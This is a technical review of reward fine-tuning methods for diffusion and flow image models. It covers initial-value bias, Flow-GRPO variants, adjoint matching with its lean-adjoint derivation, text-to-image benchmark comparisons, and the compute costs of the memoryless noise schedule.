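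*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* compares methods at a GenEval score of 0.95. Flow-GRPO's diversity on the test prompts was 0.155, about half the base model's 0.302. In the Gaussian examples, initial-value bias leaves the distribution too wide, so the bias is not an obvious cause of this loss of diversity. The tilted distribution may itself be less diverse than the base model, but no one has computed its diversity for this task.

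### Successors that change where the noise enters

Several later methods add less noise, partly because Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves visible noise in images. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) traces the visible noise to long steps that add more variance than the noising path allows. The paper proposes a DDIM-style sampler that splits the current state into a predicted image and predicted noise. At each step, the sampler replaces an adjustable fraction $\eta^2$ of the predicted noise's variance with fresh noise.

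In this sampler, the predicted image at t = 0 is the same for every starting noise. With $\eta=1$, the first step discards the starting noise entirely, so the sampler is memoryless with any number of steps. Smaller values preserve more of the predicted noise, which the paper argues contains useful information about the image. In the Gaussian example with ten equal steps, $\eta=0.5$ leaves a correlation of about 0.51. Coefficients-Preserving Sampling, which *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes as another way to reduce Flow-GRPO's excess noise, has a similar trade-off.

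*TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) goes further by generating mostly with the ODE and switching to the SDE only at selected steps to create branches. If noise entered only between t = 0.1 and t = 0.2, with $a=0.7$, the Gaussian example would keep a correlation of 0.82, and the path-KL optimum would achieve about a third of the intended shift. This is only a rough guide to the method, because its branches start at different times and all train the same network.

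One variant of *π_RL* (2025), a method for robot controllers, trains a second network to set how much noise to add. The mean of each step follows the ordinary ODE, without the score correction that would preserve the marginals, so the noisy process used in training has a different output distribution from the base model even before fine-tuning. After training, the controller runs deterministically without the noise network. The memoryless schedule's guarantee therefore covers neither the tilt nor the switch between samplers.

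*Smart-GRPO* (Yu, Cui and Liu, 2025) searches for noise that leads to high rewards. This resembles re-tilting the starting noise, but the method chooses the noise added during generation, and only for training. Each round of the search keeps the best-scoring candidates and centres the next round on them. The search is not designed to produce the distribution $\nu^*$ that would correct the bias, and the chosen noise no longer follows the Gaussian that the KL formula assumes.

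Models that generate in a few steps are the most exposed to the bias. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard GRPO objective for these models, with a penalty that keeps the policy near a frozen reference model. With four equal steps and no noise added in the first, the estimate above gives a correlation of 0.32 even at $a=\sqrt2$, which reduces the shift by about 10%.

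### How the methods compare

Some newer methods avoid the noisy trajectory. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) generates an image with any sampler, scores it, adds noise to it with the formula from pretraining, and trains the network on the noisy copies. Since the training states come from the noising process, the sampler's memory of its initial noise does not enter the objective. However, the method drops the future KL penalty, so it generally matches the tilted distribution only to first order in the reward. It is exact for Gaussian data with a linear reward.

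| Method | Noise during training | KL penalty | Initial-value bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | DDPM-type | none | no tilted target |
| ReFL, DRaFT | varies | none | no tilted target |
| DPOK | DDPM | each step | small, from leftover signal |
| Flow-GRPO | $a\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$ | each step | grows with fewer steps and lower a |
| TempFlow-GRPO | selected steps only | each step | potentially large |
| Path KL with constant $\sigma$ | constant | whole trajectory | large when $\sigma$ is small |
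| Learned starting distribution (Uehara and colleagues) | any positive schedule | trajectory and start | none at the optimum |
| Adjoint matching | $\sqrt{2\eta_t}$ | whole trajectory | none at the optimum |
| Reinforce Adjoint Matching | added to finished images | towards the base velocity | none from sampler memory, but the tilt is approximate |

The entries in the last column are predictions from the theory. For the policy-gradient methods, they don't account for errors from shortened gradients or early stopping.

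### Do policy-gradient researchers test for it?

Anil and colleagues name the bias as a drawback of fine-tuning with trajectory KL, and cite DPOK as an example of that penalty. The bias is less of a problem for DPOK itself, because DDPM sampling removes most of the memory of the starting noise. Bergmeister and colleagues distinguish more generally between policy-gradient methods, which optimise a bound, and optimal-control methods, which aim at the KL-regularised objective exactly. They describe the gap between path KL and endpoint KL, but don't single out the starting noise.

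*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* argues that the usual penalty on velocity differences controls the endpoint KL only indirectly, because it also punishes changes in the sampling dynamics that leave the distribution of finished samples unchanged. The paper keeps this penalty and adds a reward term that acts on the generated distribution itself. In contrast, *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) states the GRPO objective with a KL term and presents the conversion to an SDE as a way to explore. From that point of view, the noise level is a setting to tune for faster learning and cleaner images, and its effect on the optimum is easy to overlook.

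No published experiment appears to isolate the bias in a policy-gradient method. Researchers could test for it directly by training Flow-GRPO on a small problem with a known tilted distribution, keeping the reward and KL coefficient fixed and varying only the noise level and the number of steps. Before fine-tuning a large image model, trainers could use the ten-step training sampler to generate images from the same starting noise and measure how correlated their rewards are. That would show whether the sampler retains enough memory of the starting noise for the bias to matter.

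## How does adjoint matching train a model under the memoryless schedule?

Adjoint matching turns fine-tuning into a regression problem. The trainer generates samples with the memoryless schedule, takes the gradient of the reward at each finished sample, and carries it backward along the sample's trajectory. The network then learns to change its velocity in the direction of the carried-back gradient. The noise schedule determines which distribution is optimal. Adjoint matching is one method for reaching that distribution, and older training methods can use the same schedule.

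### How a small change affects future cost

Suppose a trajectory passes through the state $X_t$. Nudge that state slightly and keep all the later random noise as it was. The rest of the trajectory shifts, which changes both the control cost still to come and the final reward. The adjoint state is the gradient of this future cost:

$$a(t) = \nabla_{X_t}\left[\int_t^1 \tfrac12\|u(X_s,s)\|^2\,ds - r(X_1)\right].$$

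At t = 1 only the reward is left, so $a(1) = -\nabla r(X_1)$. Earlier values come from solving an ordinary differential equation backward in time:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -(\nabla b+\sigma\nabla u)^\top a - (\nabla u)^\top u.$$

The first term describes how the nudge spreads through the drift $b+\sigma u$, and the second how it changes the control cost. The result depends on the noise in that particular run. Averaged over all trajectories through x, it equals $\nabla J(u;x,t)$, where $J$ is the expected future cost under the current control. (The value function $V$ is the same quantity under the best control.)

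The older way to train a control is to differentiate the whole simulation. The discrete adjoint method stores the computation for every sampling step and backpropagates through all of it. This takes so much memory that implementations often discard intermediate results and recompute them. The continuous adjoint method solves the equation above numerically. The two methods converge to the same gradient as the steps shrink. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues cite several reports that training this way can be unstable.

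Stochastic optimal control matching, another earlier method, regresses directly onto an estimate of the optimal control. Its loss is convex, but the method must reweight trajectories to imitate samples from the optimal process. The variance of those weights grows exponentially with dimension, which rules the method out for images.

### From an optimality condition to a regression target

The optimal control satisfies $u^*=-\sigma\nabla V$, or equivalently $u^*=-\sigma\nabla J(u^*)$. The converse also holds: a control that satisfies

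$$u(x,t) = -\sigma(t)\,\nabla J(u;x,t)$$

at every state and time must be optimal. To see why, note that the expected future cost must equal the cost of the next short step plus the expected cost after it. In continuous time this gives

$$\partial_t J + (b+\sigma u)\cdot\nabla J + \tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta J + \tfrac12\|u\|^2 = 0.$$

Substituting $u=-\sigma\nabla J$ turns the terms containing $u$ into $-\tfrac12\sigma^2\|\nabla J\|^2$. The result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which the value function $V$ also satisfies. $J$ and $V$ both equal $-r$ at $t=1$, and under standard conditions the equation has only one solution, so $J=V$.

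Computing $\nabla J$ exactly is out of reach for an image model, but $a(t)$ is a noisy estimate with the right average. A squared-error loss recovers such averages, just as it does when a flow model learns its velocity. This gives the basic adjoint matching loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{basic}} = \frac12\int_0^1\left\|u(X_t,t)+\sigma(t)\,a(t)\right\|^2dt.$$

The trainer treats $X_t$ and $a(t)$ as fixed data and differentiates only the explicit $u(X_t,t)$. After each update, new trajectories supply new targets, which *Adjoint Sampling* (2025) describes as regression with a moving target.

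The gradient of this basic loss with respect to the network weights $\theta$ is the integral of $(\partial u/\partial\theta)^\top(u+\sigma a)$, the same gradient that the continuous adjoint method computes. Writing the method as a regression helps because it shows that part of the adjoint equation can be left out.

### The lean adjoint

Rearranging the adjoint equation gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -(\nabla b)^\top a - (\nabla u)^\top(u+\sigma a).$$

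The expression $u+\sigma a$ is the error in the regression. At the optimum, its average over trajectories through a given state is zero. The Jacobian $\nabla u$ depends only on the state and time, so the whole last term also averages to zero. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop it and define the lean adjoint by

$$\frac{d\tilde a}{dt} = -(\nabla b)^\top\tilde a, \qquad \tilde a(1) = -\nabla r(X_1).$$

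The adjoint matching loss is the basic loss with $\tilde a$ in place of $a$.

The lean adjoint is the gradient of the future cost with respect to the current state, with the control's values along the trajectory held fixed. If the state is nudged and the same values are replayed, the control cost stays the same and the nudge spreads only through the base drift. At the optimum, small changes to the control have no first-order effect on the expected cost, so ignoring how the control would change after the nudge does not alter the gradient on average.

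The gradient must drop both effects of that reaction together. DPOK's shortened gradient, discussed above, omits the change in future KL cost but still includes the fine-tuned sampler's reaction to the changed state. In the Gaussian example with reward $-x^2/2$, it gives a variance of 0.549, while the lean adjoint gives the correct value of 0.5.

In the simplest case, the base process has no drift and the lean adjoint stays constant along each trajectory. Training then regresses the control at $X_t$ onto $\sigma(t)\nabla r(X_1)$, averaged over the endpoints that the current process reaches from $X_t$. *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) points out that the full adjoint is not constant in this case, even at the optimum, where only its average change is zero.

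Leaving out the term also saves computation, because the full adjoint requires derivatives of the fine-tuned network with respect to the state, and that network changes after every update. *A Sample-Wise Adjoint Regression Framework for Mean-Field Control* (2026) uses the same simplification for control problems in which costs and dynamics depend on the distribution of a population.

### Does the lean adjoint have less noise?

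Domingo-Enrich and colleagues suggest that removing terms with zero average can reduce the variance of the targets. This isn't true in every case, as this reference's own calculation for standard Gaussian data and the linear path shows. Suppose a quadratic reward gives the tilted distribution a variance of $\tau^2$. At the optimum under the memoryless schedule,

$$\frac{\text{variance of } a(t) \text{ given } X_t}{\text{variance of } \tilde a(t) \text{ given } X_t} = \frac{\tau^2\left(t^2+(1-t)^2\right)}{\tau^2t^2+(1-t)^2}.$$

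If the reward narrows the distribution to $\tau^2=0.5$, the ratio is 2/3 at t = 0.5, so the full adjoint is less noisy. The optimal control pulls trajectories together, which reduces the effect of a nudge. If the reward widens the distribution to $\tau^2=2$, the ratio is 4/3 and the lean adjoint is less noisy.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that the full adjoint states were much larger for their image model, and they consider this a major reason why adjoint matching did better than the continuous adjoint method. This evidence comes from training, whereas the formula applies at the optimum.

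### What the theory guarantees

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected lean loss. A control is a critical point if, with the trajectories and targets held fixed, no small change to it at any state or time alters the loss to first order.

The proof shows that the dropped term vanishes on average at any critical point, without assuming that the point is optimal. A critical control $\hat u$ must equal the average of its targets, so the average of $\hat u+\sigma\tilde a$ given the state is zero. The dropped term is this sum multiplied by $\nabla\hat u$, so it also averages to zero and can be added back to the averaged equation for $\tilde a$. That equation is then the same as the one for the average of $a$, which has only one solution, so the two averages are equal. Therefore $\hat u=-\sigma\nabla J(\hat u)$, and $\hat u$ must be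 optimal.

This does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. Away from it, the lean loss generally has a different gradient from the original objective, so a step that improves the regression can increase the cost. The result also assumes that the control can be any function, but a network with finitely many weights can represent only some functions. Training may reach a point where no change to the weights helps, even though a better control exists.

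In the Gaussian example with reward $-x^2/2$, the target variance is 0.5 and the base model's variance is 1. If each round fits the regression exactly to trajectories from the previous control, the first three rounds give variances of 0.432, 0.513 and 0.499. With a reward nine times as strong, the target is 0.1 and the first three rounds give 0.06, 0.19 and 0.09. The variance still converges in this example, but the early overshoot is larger. Practical training takes small gradient steps instead of fitting each round exactly, which should reduce these swings.

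### The algorithm for a flow model

For the linear path, the memoryless schedule is $\sigma(t)^2=2(1-t)/t$. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base network, so $v_\theta=v_{\text{base}}$ and the control is zero at first. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Draw $X_0$ from a standard Gaussian and generate a trajectory with the current model, using a new Gaussian draw $\varepsilon_t$ at every step:

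$$X_{t+h} = X_t+h\left(2v_\theta(X_t,t)-\frac{X_t}{t}\right)+\sqrt h\,\sigma(t)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

2. Evaluate the reward gradient at the finished sample and set $\tilde a_1=-\nabla r(X_1)$.

3. Carry this vector backward along the stored trajectory, using the frozen base network:

$$\tilde a_{t-h} = \tilde a_t+h\left(2\nabla v_{\text{base}}(X_t,t)-\frac{1}{t}I\right)^\top\tilde a_t.$$

4. Update the weights $\theta$ by gradient descent on

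$$\sum_t\left\|\frac{2}{\sigma(t)}\big(v_\theta(X_t,t)-v_{\text{base}}(X_t,t)\big)+\sigma(t)\,\tilde a_t\right\|^2.$$

In the third step, automatic differentiation multiplies the vector by the Jacobian without building the matrix, which takes about as much compute as one backward pass through the base network. The loss contains the factor $2/\sigma$ because changing the velocity by $\delta$ changes the sampler's drift by $2\delta$, and the control $u$ enters the drift as $\sigma u$.

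Setting the expression inside the norm to zero gives the target for the velocity,

$$v_{\text{base}}(X_t,t)-\frac{1-t}{t}\,\tilde a_t.$$

For standard Gaussian data and the reward $cx$, the lean adjoint is $-ct/(t^2+(1-t)^2)$ on every trajectory. Every trajectory through a given state therefore gives the same target, which is the velocity of a flow model for $N(c,1)$. With other data or rewards, trajectories through the same state generally give different targets, and the network has to learn their mean.

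The reward must be differentiable, whereas policy-gradient methods need only its value. For a diffusion model that predicts noise, the trainer samples with DDPM and regresses the change in predicted noise in the same way.

### Adjustments in the published implementation

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues made several changes to this algorithm for their image model. They offset the schedule near t = 0 to avoid infinite noise, and near t = 1, where $\sigma$ would otherwise approach zero. A very small $\sigma$ forces the tuned velocity to stay almost equal to the base velocity. This constraint is correct in theory, but a slightly larger $\sigma$ made fine-tuning substantially faster.

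The last sampling step adds noise to the image, which can distort the reward gradient. Adjoint matching therefore replaces that step with a noiseless one before evaluating the gradient. The two versions of the step agree as the step size goes to zero.

They also compute the loss at only 20 of the 40 time steps: the last ten and ten chosen at random from the first thirty. Each early step has a one-in-three chance of being chosen, so on average it gets a third of the weight of a late step. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* shows that positive time-dependent weights leave the critical points of such a loss unchanged, so skipping steps saves computation and, in theory, doesn't change the solution.

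The remaining change, clipping, does affect the theory. When the squared error at a time step exceeds a threshold, the implementation replaces it with the threshold, so that step contributes no gradient. Almost all terms from the last ten steps fall below the threshold, but only about a quarter of those from the first ten do. Because clipping removes only the largest errors, the network may no longer learn the mean of its targets. The proof about critical points does not cover the clipped loss.

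Domingo-Enrich and colleagues clip because the targets near t = 0 were much larger than those near t = 1 and could outweigh the later steps, which they found critical for good results. The noise schedule is largest near t = 0, and the lean adjoint tends to grow as it is computed backward in time. In the Gaussian example with a linear reward, however, the target $\sigma\tilde a$ goes to zero at both ends. The two cases likely differ because an image model's drift can push nearby states towards different images, which amplifies the effect of a small early change.

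### The text-to-image benchmark

The main experiment used a flow model that generates 512×512 images from text, working in the compressed representation of an autoencoder. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues had trained the model on licensed pairs of images and captions. Fine-tuning and evaluation both used 40 sampling steps. The reward was the ImageReward score multiplied by a weight of 1,000, 2,500 or 12,500. They ran each fine-tuning method three times, each time with a different random set of 40,000 prompts, and evaluated it on 1,000 test prompts.

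Three baselines use reward gradients but no KL penalty. DRaFT-1 differentiates the reward through the last sampling step only, and DRaFT-40 through all 40. ReFL takes an intermediate noisy state, predicts the finished image from it, and raises the reward of that prediction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead learns from comparisons between pairs of images. The discrete and continuous adjoint methods have the same KL-regularised objective as adjoint matching and are run with the largest reward weight, 12,500.

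Each table cell gives the score with memoryless sampling first and with the noiseless ODE second. None of the four measures was the training reward.

| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.15 / 28.32 | 17.25 / 18.15 | 16.19 / 17.89 | 53.60 / 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.18 / 30.95 | 19.38 / 19.37 | 24.61 / 24.37 | 25.54 / 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 26.94 / 30.07 | 18.34 / 19.45 | 19.98 / 24.06 | 41.98 / 36.53 |
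| ReFL | 28.59 / 30.06 | 18.68 / 19.07 | 22.24 / 23.06 | 32.71 / 32.69 |
| DPO | 24.11 / 27.77 | 17.24 / 17.92 | 16.15 / 17.30 | 53.27 / 54.11 |
| Continuous adjoint, weight 12,500 | 26.99 / 29.49 | 18.33 / 18.98 | 20.83 / 21.34 | 46.59 / 48.41 |
| Discrete adjoint, weight 12,500 | 28.04 / 29.28 | 18.44 / 18.82 | 20.04 / 19.73 | 54.90 / 53.36 |
| Adjoint matching, weight 1,000 | 30.36 / 31.41 | 19.29 / 19.57 | 24.12 / 23.29 | 40.89 / 43.10 |
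| Adjoint matching, weight 2,500 | 30.59 / 31.64 | 19.49 / 19.71 | 24.85 / 24.12 | 37.07 / 39.88 |
| Adjoint matching, weight 12,500 | 30.62 / 31.65 | 19.50 / 19.76 | 24.95 / 24.49 | 34.50 / 37.24 |

DRaFT-1 is the strongest baseline on most of the quality scores. Adjoint matching at weight 12,500 is clearly more diverse, scoring 37.24 (standard error 1.57) with the ODE against 27.39 (1.14) for DRaFT-1. The differences in quality are smaller. Adjoint matching's ODE PickScore is higher by several standard errors and its ClipScore by about two, but the HPS v2 scores are too close to distinguish. At weight 1,000, adjoint matching keeps more diversity but has a lower HPS v2 score than DRaFT-1.

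The table shows that adjoint matching achieves quality similar to or better than DRaFT-1's, with much less loss of diversity. This is narrower than Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' conclusion that their approach beats the existing baselines on all metrics. They also plotted quality against diversity for different reward weights and, for DRaFT-1, different numbers of training iterations. Adjoint matching had the better trade-off overall, so the result does not depend only on when they stopped training with DRaFT-1.

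Raising the reward weight from 1,000 to 12,500 lowers diversity, as expected from a stronger tilt, but raises the quality scores only slightly. Incomplete training may be part of the reason. The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients by their recent size, so multiplying a dominant reward by 12.5 changes each update much less than it changes the optimum.

The DPO result is little evidence of how the method usually performs. Wallace and colleagues, who introduced DPO for diffusion models, trained on curated, high-quality images. In this benchmark, the current model generated the pairs and the reward model supplied the preferences. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues conclude only that DPO is not competitive when the model trains on its own samples and the base model is not already good.

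They also combined the fine-tuned model with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the velocities predicted with and without the prompt. Stronger guidance made images match their prompts better but reduced diversity. They had fine-tuned only the prompted model, and guidance does not in general sample from the tilted distribution.

### How much comes from the schedule, and how much from the loss?

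Every fine-tuned model in the benchmark, including the baselines, used the memoryless schedule during training. The benchmark therefore compares training methods under one schedule and does not measure the benefit of the schedule itself.

The three methods with a KL penalty give the best evidence about the loss, because at weight 12,500 they have the same objective and optimum. With memoryless sampling, adjoint matching raised HPS v2 by 8.8 points over the base model, compared with 4.6 for the continuous adjoint and 3.9 for the discrete adjoint. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues ran all the methods for roughly the same time. Fully converged runs would all produce the same distribution, so the gap comes from how far each method's training got in that time.

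Other settings may have contributed to the gap. The discrete adjoint was unstable at the common learning rate, so its reported runs used half that rate. The continuous adjoint's clipping threshold was 1,000 times that of adjoint matching, to allow for its larger adjoint states. Adjoint matching was the more effective recipe in practice, but the results do not isolate the lean adjoint's contribution to the gain.

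DRaFT and ReFL use a different gradient from adjoint matching, and their objective also lacks the KL penalty, which could explain their lower diversity. Comparing them with adjoint matching therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the lean loss either.

The earlier ablation with constant $\sigma=1$ is the relevant comparison for the schedule, but slow training may account for part of the gap. No row in the benchmark pairs a constant schedule with an older loss, so the benchmark cannot show whether the gains from the schedule and the loss are independent.

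### A derivation from control theory

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues originally found the lean loss by removing terms and then checking that the optimum was still correct. Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026), in *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*, derive it from a general condition for optimal control. The condition uses the Hamiltonian, which combines the immediate cost of a control with its effect on future cost. When the noise depends only on time, the relevant part is

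$$\tfrac12\|u\|^2+(b+\sigma u)\cdot p,$$

where p is the gradient of expected future cost. The minimum is at $u=-\sigma p$. Replacing p with the lean adjoint and completing the square gives the original adjoint matching loss, up to terms that do not depend on u.

The same approach works for other convex control costs and for drifts that depend on the control in more complicated ways. Domingo-Enrich and Han give robot thrusters and financial transaction costs as possible applications. These cases may have no simple formula for the best control, in which case the trainer has to minimise the Hamiltonian numerically.

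In ordinary diffusion and flow models, the noise coefficient $\sigma$ depends only on time. If it also depended on the state, a small change to the state would change the effect of later noise, and the adjoint equation would need additional terms. If it depended on the control as well, the method would also need the second derivatives of the future cost, a matrix with as many rows and columns as the state has dimensions.

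Domingo-Enrich and Han tested the additional terms on processes whose noise is proportional to the state. In one experiment, the target had three equally weighted modes in 2 to 20 dimensions. The lean loss missed the same mode at every dimension, while the general loss kept all three at dimension 20 and gave more accurate mode weights at every dimension. In the other experiment, they steered a 16-dimensional representation of handwritten digits towards the digit 5, and the general loss again came closer to the target. The lean loss's failures in these experiments do not affect the image models above.

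They also relate adjoint matching to the method of successive approximations, a classical algorithm that alternates between simulating a process, computing adjoints backward, and improving the control. With random dynamics, the classical adjoint at time t can depend only on noise up to t, which makes its equation hard to solve. The lean adjoint uses later noise, but regression averages over it. Gradient descent on the expected lean loss, over all possible controls, is therefore a continuous version of the classical algorithm, and the exact regressions in the Gaussian example above are the full-step version.

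This connection suggests how training might fail, since without randomness, full steps can diverge when the new control no longer fits the trajectories used to compute it. Domingo-Enrich and Han recommend limiting each update to a neighbourhood of the current control. They leave a proof of convergence for adjoint matching to future work, and their results do not extend to controls restricted to a particular network. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) changes the base process so that the lean adjoint has a closed form. The optimal control is a fixed point of that paper's training procedure, but convergence is also not guaranteed in general.

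## What does the memoryless schedule cost in image quality and compute?

The memoryless schedule makes training compute-intensive but does little harm to the quality of the final images. Its noise is so large near t = 0 that a sampler needs many short steps, and images generated with few steps are poor. After training, a developer can avoid that loss by switching to the noiseless ODE. During training, however, adjoint matching has to simulate the noisy trajectories and carry a gradient back along each one. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* replaces both computations and trains up to four times faster, but it relies on some approximations.

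### Infinite noise and finite steps

Samplers usually advance by Euler steps. They evaluate the drift and the noise level once, at the start of a step, and hold them fixed for its whole length h. The exact memoryless schedule is infinite at t = 0, so a sampler cannot take even the first step. The offset schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, $\sigma(t)^2 = 2(1-t+h)/(t+h)$, makes that step finite. With a perfect network and the matching drift, it gives

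$$X_h = h\,m - 2h\,X_0 + \sqrt{2(1+h)}\;\varepsilon,$$

where m is the mean of the data and $\varepsilon$ is a new Gaussian draw. The correct state at time h is almost pure noise, with a variance close to 1. The Euler step gives a variance of about 2, however small h is. Later steps remove the excess slowly: near t = 0, the variance after k steps is about $1+1/k$. Shorter steps help because the sampler can take more of them before the state begins to resemble an image.

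The table shows this reference's own calculations for unit-Gaussian data.

| Sampler | Steps | Variance at t = 0.2 (exact: 0.68) | Variance of finished samples (exact: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, offset | 10 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Memoryless, offset | 40 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ODE | 10 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| ODE | 40 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

In this example, the early error does not last, because the score term pulls the variance back, and the final samples are closer to the true distribution than those of the ODE. A real network may not correct this error as well, because it learned the score only on states with the right amount of noise. With ten steps, it receives states at t = 0.2 whose variance is 75% too high, and its score may be inaccurate there.

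The last step of generation introduces another error. It adds noise of variance $4h^2$, so unless the sampler omits that noise, the finished sample contains white noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.2 after ten steps and 0.05 after 40. This is hard to notice with the unit Gaussian, because the noise barely changes a variance of 1. But images have many directions in which the data hardly vary, such as very fine texture, and the leftover noise can dominate there. The ODE avoids this problem because its last Euler step lands exactly on the correct value in any direction where the data have one fixed value.

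### Does changing the schedule bring the bias back?

Any finite schedule leaves some dependence on the starting noise, but it can be very small. As calculated earlier, for unit-Gaussian data, a sampler that skips the infinite part of the schedule and starts at t = 1/40 with pure noise leaves a correlation of about 0.026 between the starting noise and the final sample. With a linear reward, fine-tuning would miss only 0.07% of the intended shift, far less than the other errors in a real training run.

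In a direction with standard deviation 3, the correlation rises to 0.077 and the loss to 0.6%. For two narrow modes at +9 and −9, the starting point explains about 5% of the variance in which mode a run reaches, so a weak reward favoring one mode would lose about 5% of its intended effect.

The offset schedule is safer than starting late, because the excess noise that spoils its early states also replaces nearly all of the starting noise in the first step. In the formula for $X_h$ above, $X_0$ has a weight of 0.05 at 40 steps, compared with 1.43 for the new noise. The correlation between $X_0$ and $X_h$ has magnitude 0.035 for any data distribution. A standard result about Gaussian variables implies that no function of the starting noise can have a correlation above 0.035 with any function of the finished sample. For a weak reward, initial-value bias can therefore remove at most 0.12% of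 the intended gain.

### Image quality at different numbers of steps

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured how the number of sampling steps affects image quality for the base model and models they fine-tuned with 40 steps. The table gives ImageReward scores for the base model and adjoint matching.

| Sampling steps | Base, memoryless | Base, ODE | Fine-tuned, memoryless | Fine-tuned, ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
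| 10 | −2.279 | −1.386 | −2.104 | 0.607 |
| 40 | −1.384 | −0.920 | 0.882 | 0.778 |
| 200 | about −0.86 | about −0.86 | 0.869 | 0.766 |

For the base model, the memoryless and ODE samplers score the same at 100 steps, as they should if the network is accurate and the steps are short. With fewer steps, the memoryless sampler scores worse, and it needs 40 steps to match the ODE sampler at 10.

At ten sampling steps, the fine-tuned model's score depends heavily on the sampler. It scores 2.0 above the base model with the ODE sampler but only 0.18 above it with the memoryless one, so almost none of the improvement from fine-tuning is visible with memoryless sampling. Training under $\sqrt{2\eta_t}$ permits the switch to the ODE sampler, as Theorem 1 guarantees for an ideal model, so a user who wants fast generation has no reason to sample with noise.

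During training, the developer cannot avoid the noise this way. Adjoint matching evaluates the reward gradient on images from the 40-step memoryless sampler, and at the start of training those images are about as good as ten-step ODE images. In discrete steps, the KL penalty also compares the fine-tuned sampler with the coarse base sampler. Training therefore tilts the distribution that 40 noisy steps produce, which is worse than the one the base model can produce with the ODE.

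Fine-tuning appears to make up for much of this loss. The base model gains about 0.5 when memoryless sampling goes from 40 steps to 200, but the fine-tuned model gains nothing. Its network seems to have learned to produce good images despite the errors of a 40-step solver. Fine-tuning does not make up for the larger errors of a 10-step solver.

Fine-tuning at 40 steps also limits the benefit of generating with more steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found that generating with 100 or 200 steps instead of 40 made no significant difference for adjoint matching, apart from slightly higher diversity. They suggest fine-tuning with more steps if the model will use more at generation. With only ten generation steps, adjoint matching lost its advantage over DRaFT-1 on every measure except diversity.

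### Where the training time goes

One iteration of adjoint matching in these experiments processed 40 images on two A100 GPUs and took 156 seconds. The thousand iterations of a run therefore took about 43 hours. For each image, an iteration involves

- 40 forward passes through the current network, one per sampling step;
- one forward and one backward pass through the reward model;
- 40 backward passes through the base network, to carry the lean adjoint from t = 1 to the start;
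- 20 more passes to compute the loss gradient at the selected times.

The GPU can run the last group in parallel, but it has to run the sampling steps one at a time, and the adjoint steps too. Other methods in the same benchmark used the following amounts of compute, calculated from the total training times.

| Method | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|
| ReFL | 29 |
| DRaFT-1 | 35 |
| DRaFT-40 | 99 |
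| Discrete adjoint | 152 |
| Adjoint matching | 156 |
| Continuous adjoint | 204 |

The lean adjoint takes less time than the continuous adjoint, but not less than the discrete adjoint, which makes a similar number of passes through the networks.

DRaFT-1 also generated its training images with 40 memoryless steps, but it backpropagates through only one of them. Its 35 seconds are therefore an upper limit on the time needed to simulate the noisy trajectory, so most of the 156 seconds must go to computing the adjoint and the loss.

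Adding the noise takes almost no computation. With 50 steps on the image model SiT-XL/2, *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* measured 83.8 seconds per iteration for both the stochastic and deterministic versions of the method. The stochastic version took 47.6 seconds when it backpropagated through only ten steps. The schedule takes a lot of compute because it needs many steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

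Taking fewer noisy steps can increase the total compute needed for training. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* reports that, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adjoint matching reached a PickScore of 23.00 in 64 GPU-hours with 40 steps, but needed 80 GPU-hours to reach 23.03 with ten steps. Each ten-step iteration used less compute, but the coarse trajectories gave worse samples and worse adjoints, so training needed more iterations.

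### Replacing the base process

Both simulations are necessary because the base drift contains a large neural network. Efficient adjoint matching replaces that drift with a linear one and changes the reward to compensate.

The new base process is the memoryless process for a very simple model, one whose data are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\gamma$. (The paper writes $\gamma$ as $2C-1$.) At time t, its states have variance $N_t = \gamma t^2+(1-t)^2$, and its drift is

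$$b(x,t) = \left(\frac1t-\frac{2(1-t)}{t\,N_t}\right)x.$$

This process has the same noise schedule as before, and the noisy sample $X_t$ given the finished sample $X_1$ is still Gaussian with mean $tX_1$ and variance $(1-t)^2$. The paper proves that no other linear drift has these properties under the memoryless schedule.

Tilting this Gaussian by the original reward would give the wrong distribution, because the Gaussian knows nothing about images. The method therefore uses the corrected reward

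$$\hat r(x) = r(x)+\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log\mathcal N(x;\,0,\gamma I).$$

Multiplying the Gaussian density by $\exp(\hat r(x))$ cancels the Gaussian and leaves $p_{\text{base}}(x)\exp(r(x))$, which is the tilted distribution up to a constant. Methods for sampling from an energy function, the physics problem mentioned at the start, use the same technique. Training needs only the gradient of $\hat r$, which is the reward gradient plus the base model's score at t = 1 plus $x/\gamma$.

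Since the drift is linear, the lean adjoint no longer requires a simulation. The Jacobian of the drift is a number times the identity matrix, so the adjoint equation has the solution

$$\tilde a(t) = -\frac{\gamma t}{N_t}\,\nabla\hat r(X_1).$$

The trainer evaluates one gradient at the finished image and rescales it for each time used in the loss. With $\gamma=1$ and a linear reward on unit-Gaussian data, this rescaling gives $-ct/(t^2+(1-t)^2)$, as in the earlier example.

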